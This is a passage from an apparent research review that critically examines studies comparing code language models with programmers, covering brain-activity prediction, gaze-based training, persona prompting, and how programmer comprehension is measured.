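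The average correlation (on a standard rescaling) for the 10,000 best-predicted voxels was 0.54 to 0.58 for code, depending on which of six models supplied the vectors, and 0.46 to 0.49 for prose. These figures overstate how well the vectors predict brain activity, because they come from the best 10,000 of about 131,000 voxels, measured at roughly 68 moments. If the predictions were unrelated to brain activity, the best 10,000 would still average about 0.23, and more in practice because successive scans resemble each other.

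Karas and colleagues report that the models predicted activity better for code than for prose, with p below 0.001. That test compares 25 analysis settings, such as how many earlier moments to include, all applied to the same 23 people, so it shows that the difference in this group doesn't depend on the settings. The test across participants is the evidence for whether the difference would hold for other programmers. Its averages were 0.56 and 0.47, with a p of 0.060. This result is suggestive, but the paper's title overstates it.

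Even if the difference between code and prose is real, it could have several explanations. Karas and colleagues think that the predictable structure of code may lead people and models to more similar representations. They also found that the models' vectors for code were simpler, with about 376 numbers capturing 99% of their variation, compared with 499 for prose. A prediction based on fewer numbers is less likely to fit noise, so the code condition may have had an advantage that has little to do with the brain.

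If a model's states predict a person's brain signal, the two vary together. They are bound to do so to some extent, because both depend on what the person is typing. Someone who starts a loop presses certain keys, sees certain symbols and thinks about repetition, while the model receives the loop's text. A list of the symbols on the screen might predict part of the same signal without the model's states. The prediction can be credited to what the model has learned only if it is more accurate than predictions from such a list and from an untrained copy of the model.

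Karas and colleagues tested eight layers in each model, from the first to one near the end, and found no significant difference in how well the layers predicted brain activity. As with follow-up attention, a match that already appears in the first layer probably comes more from the text than from anything like reasoning.

The brain regions that the models predicted best also varied between people, overlapping by 39%, compared with 66% between model layers for the same person. A plot of the participants showed no strong relation between how well the models predicted someone's brain activity and that person's grades or years of coding. One might expect such a relation if good programmers and good models represented programs in the same way, but 23 students are too few to rule one out.

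### Making a model more like a programmer

In all these comparisons, researchers study existing models without changing them, so they can't tell whether resemblance causes anything. Training on gaze data changes the resemblance deliberately. EyeTrans (2024) built programmers' attention into a transformer that summarises code, and Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to larger code models in *Enhancing Code LLM Training with Programmer Attention*. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* cites a substantial body of work in which training natural-language models on human visual attention improved their performance. For that reason, it limits its own negative conclusion to SHAP and eye tracking.

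If gaze training improves a code model's summaries, that shows gaze data is useful, but it doesn't show that human-like focus caused the improvement. Gaze data records which tokens skilled readers spent time on, and much of that may reflect a preference for names over punctuation. To test this, a second copy of the model could be trained on the same gaze scores shuffled among tokens of the same kind. Names would still score higher than brackets, but the scores would no longer mark the particular names that people looked at. Only an improvement over that copy would come from where people looked.

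Training a model on programmers' gaze also makes its resemblance to them less informative. When a model's attention matches that of programmers without such training, the match may reflect something about the task. But a model trained to match can do so with a few attention weights and compute its answers mostly elsewhere. A developer who looked at those weights would see a reassuring resemblance to a programmer reading code, but would understand no better why the model gave its answer.

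The direct way to test whether gaze training makes a model easier to understand would be to have programmers predict the outputs or errors of two copies of the model, one with gaze training and one without. Better summaries from the gaze-trained copy wouldn't show that it is easier to understand, since a model can improve and become harder to predict at the same time.

Prompting is an easier way to make a model more like people, but it has had little effect so far. Giving GPT-3.5 two human-written summaries to imitate made its summaries more like those of people, but did not bring its focus closer to theirs. Rong and colleagues told models to act as a bachelor's student, a PhD student or a senior engineer. Agreement with the corresponding group mostly stayed the same and sometimes fell. In both cases, the prompt may have changed how the model writes without much changing how it processes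 code.

### Measuring what programmers understand

Each of these studies uses human comprehension as the standard, but nobody can observe comprehension directly either. Researchers ask people whether they understood, test them with questions, time them or record their brain activity, and these measures often disagree.

In the data that Rong and colleagues used, people said they had understood the code in 69.5% of cases but answered at least half the questions correctly in only 50.2%. So a model that matched people's own judgements of their understanding would often fail to match their performance on the questions. The questions are also an imperfect measure, because there were only three, with four options each, and someone who guessed would get at least two right, and so count as having understood, about 16% of the time.

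The students in the obfuscation study took much longer once the names had lost their meaning, but scrambling the control flow as well made them hardly any slower. By response time, the two versions are about equally hard, even though accuracy fell further, from 39% with uninformative names to 31% with both changes. Students may have given up on the hardest version, which would shorten their times without making the code any easier. Le and colleagues contrast this levelling off with the models' written reasoning, which mostly grew longer as the code became more obfuscated, but the comparison is loose because the models' figures come from a different set of programs.

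Measuring properties of the code is no substitute for asking readers. A metric such as cyclomatic complexity gives a program the same score for every reader, but the professionals and undergraduates in Scalabrino and colleagues' study differed greatly in what they could understand. Scalabrino and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict whether people had understood a program, with F1 scores between 60% and 66%. If Rong and colleagues computed their scores in the same way, calling every program understandable would score higher than these classifiers.

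Correct answers can also be misleading evidence of understanding. Gopstein and colleagues (2020), whose study Abdelsalam and colleagues describe, asked programmers to think aloud while reading confusing code. Some worked out the right result from clues such as test output, even though they misunderstood how the code worked. A comparison based on correct answers would credit these programmers, and any model that used the same clues, with understanding the code.
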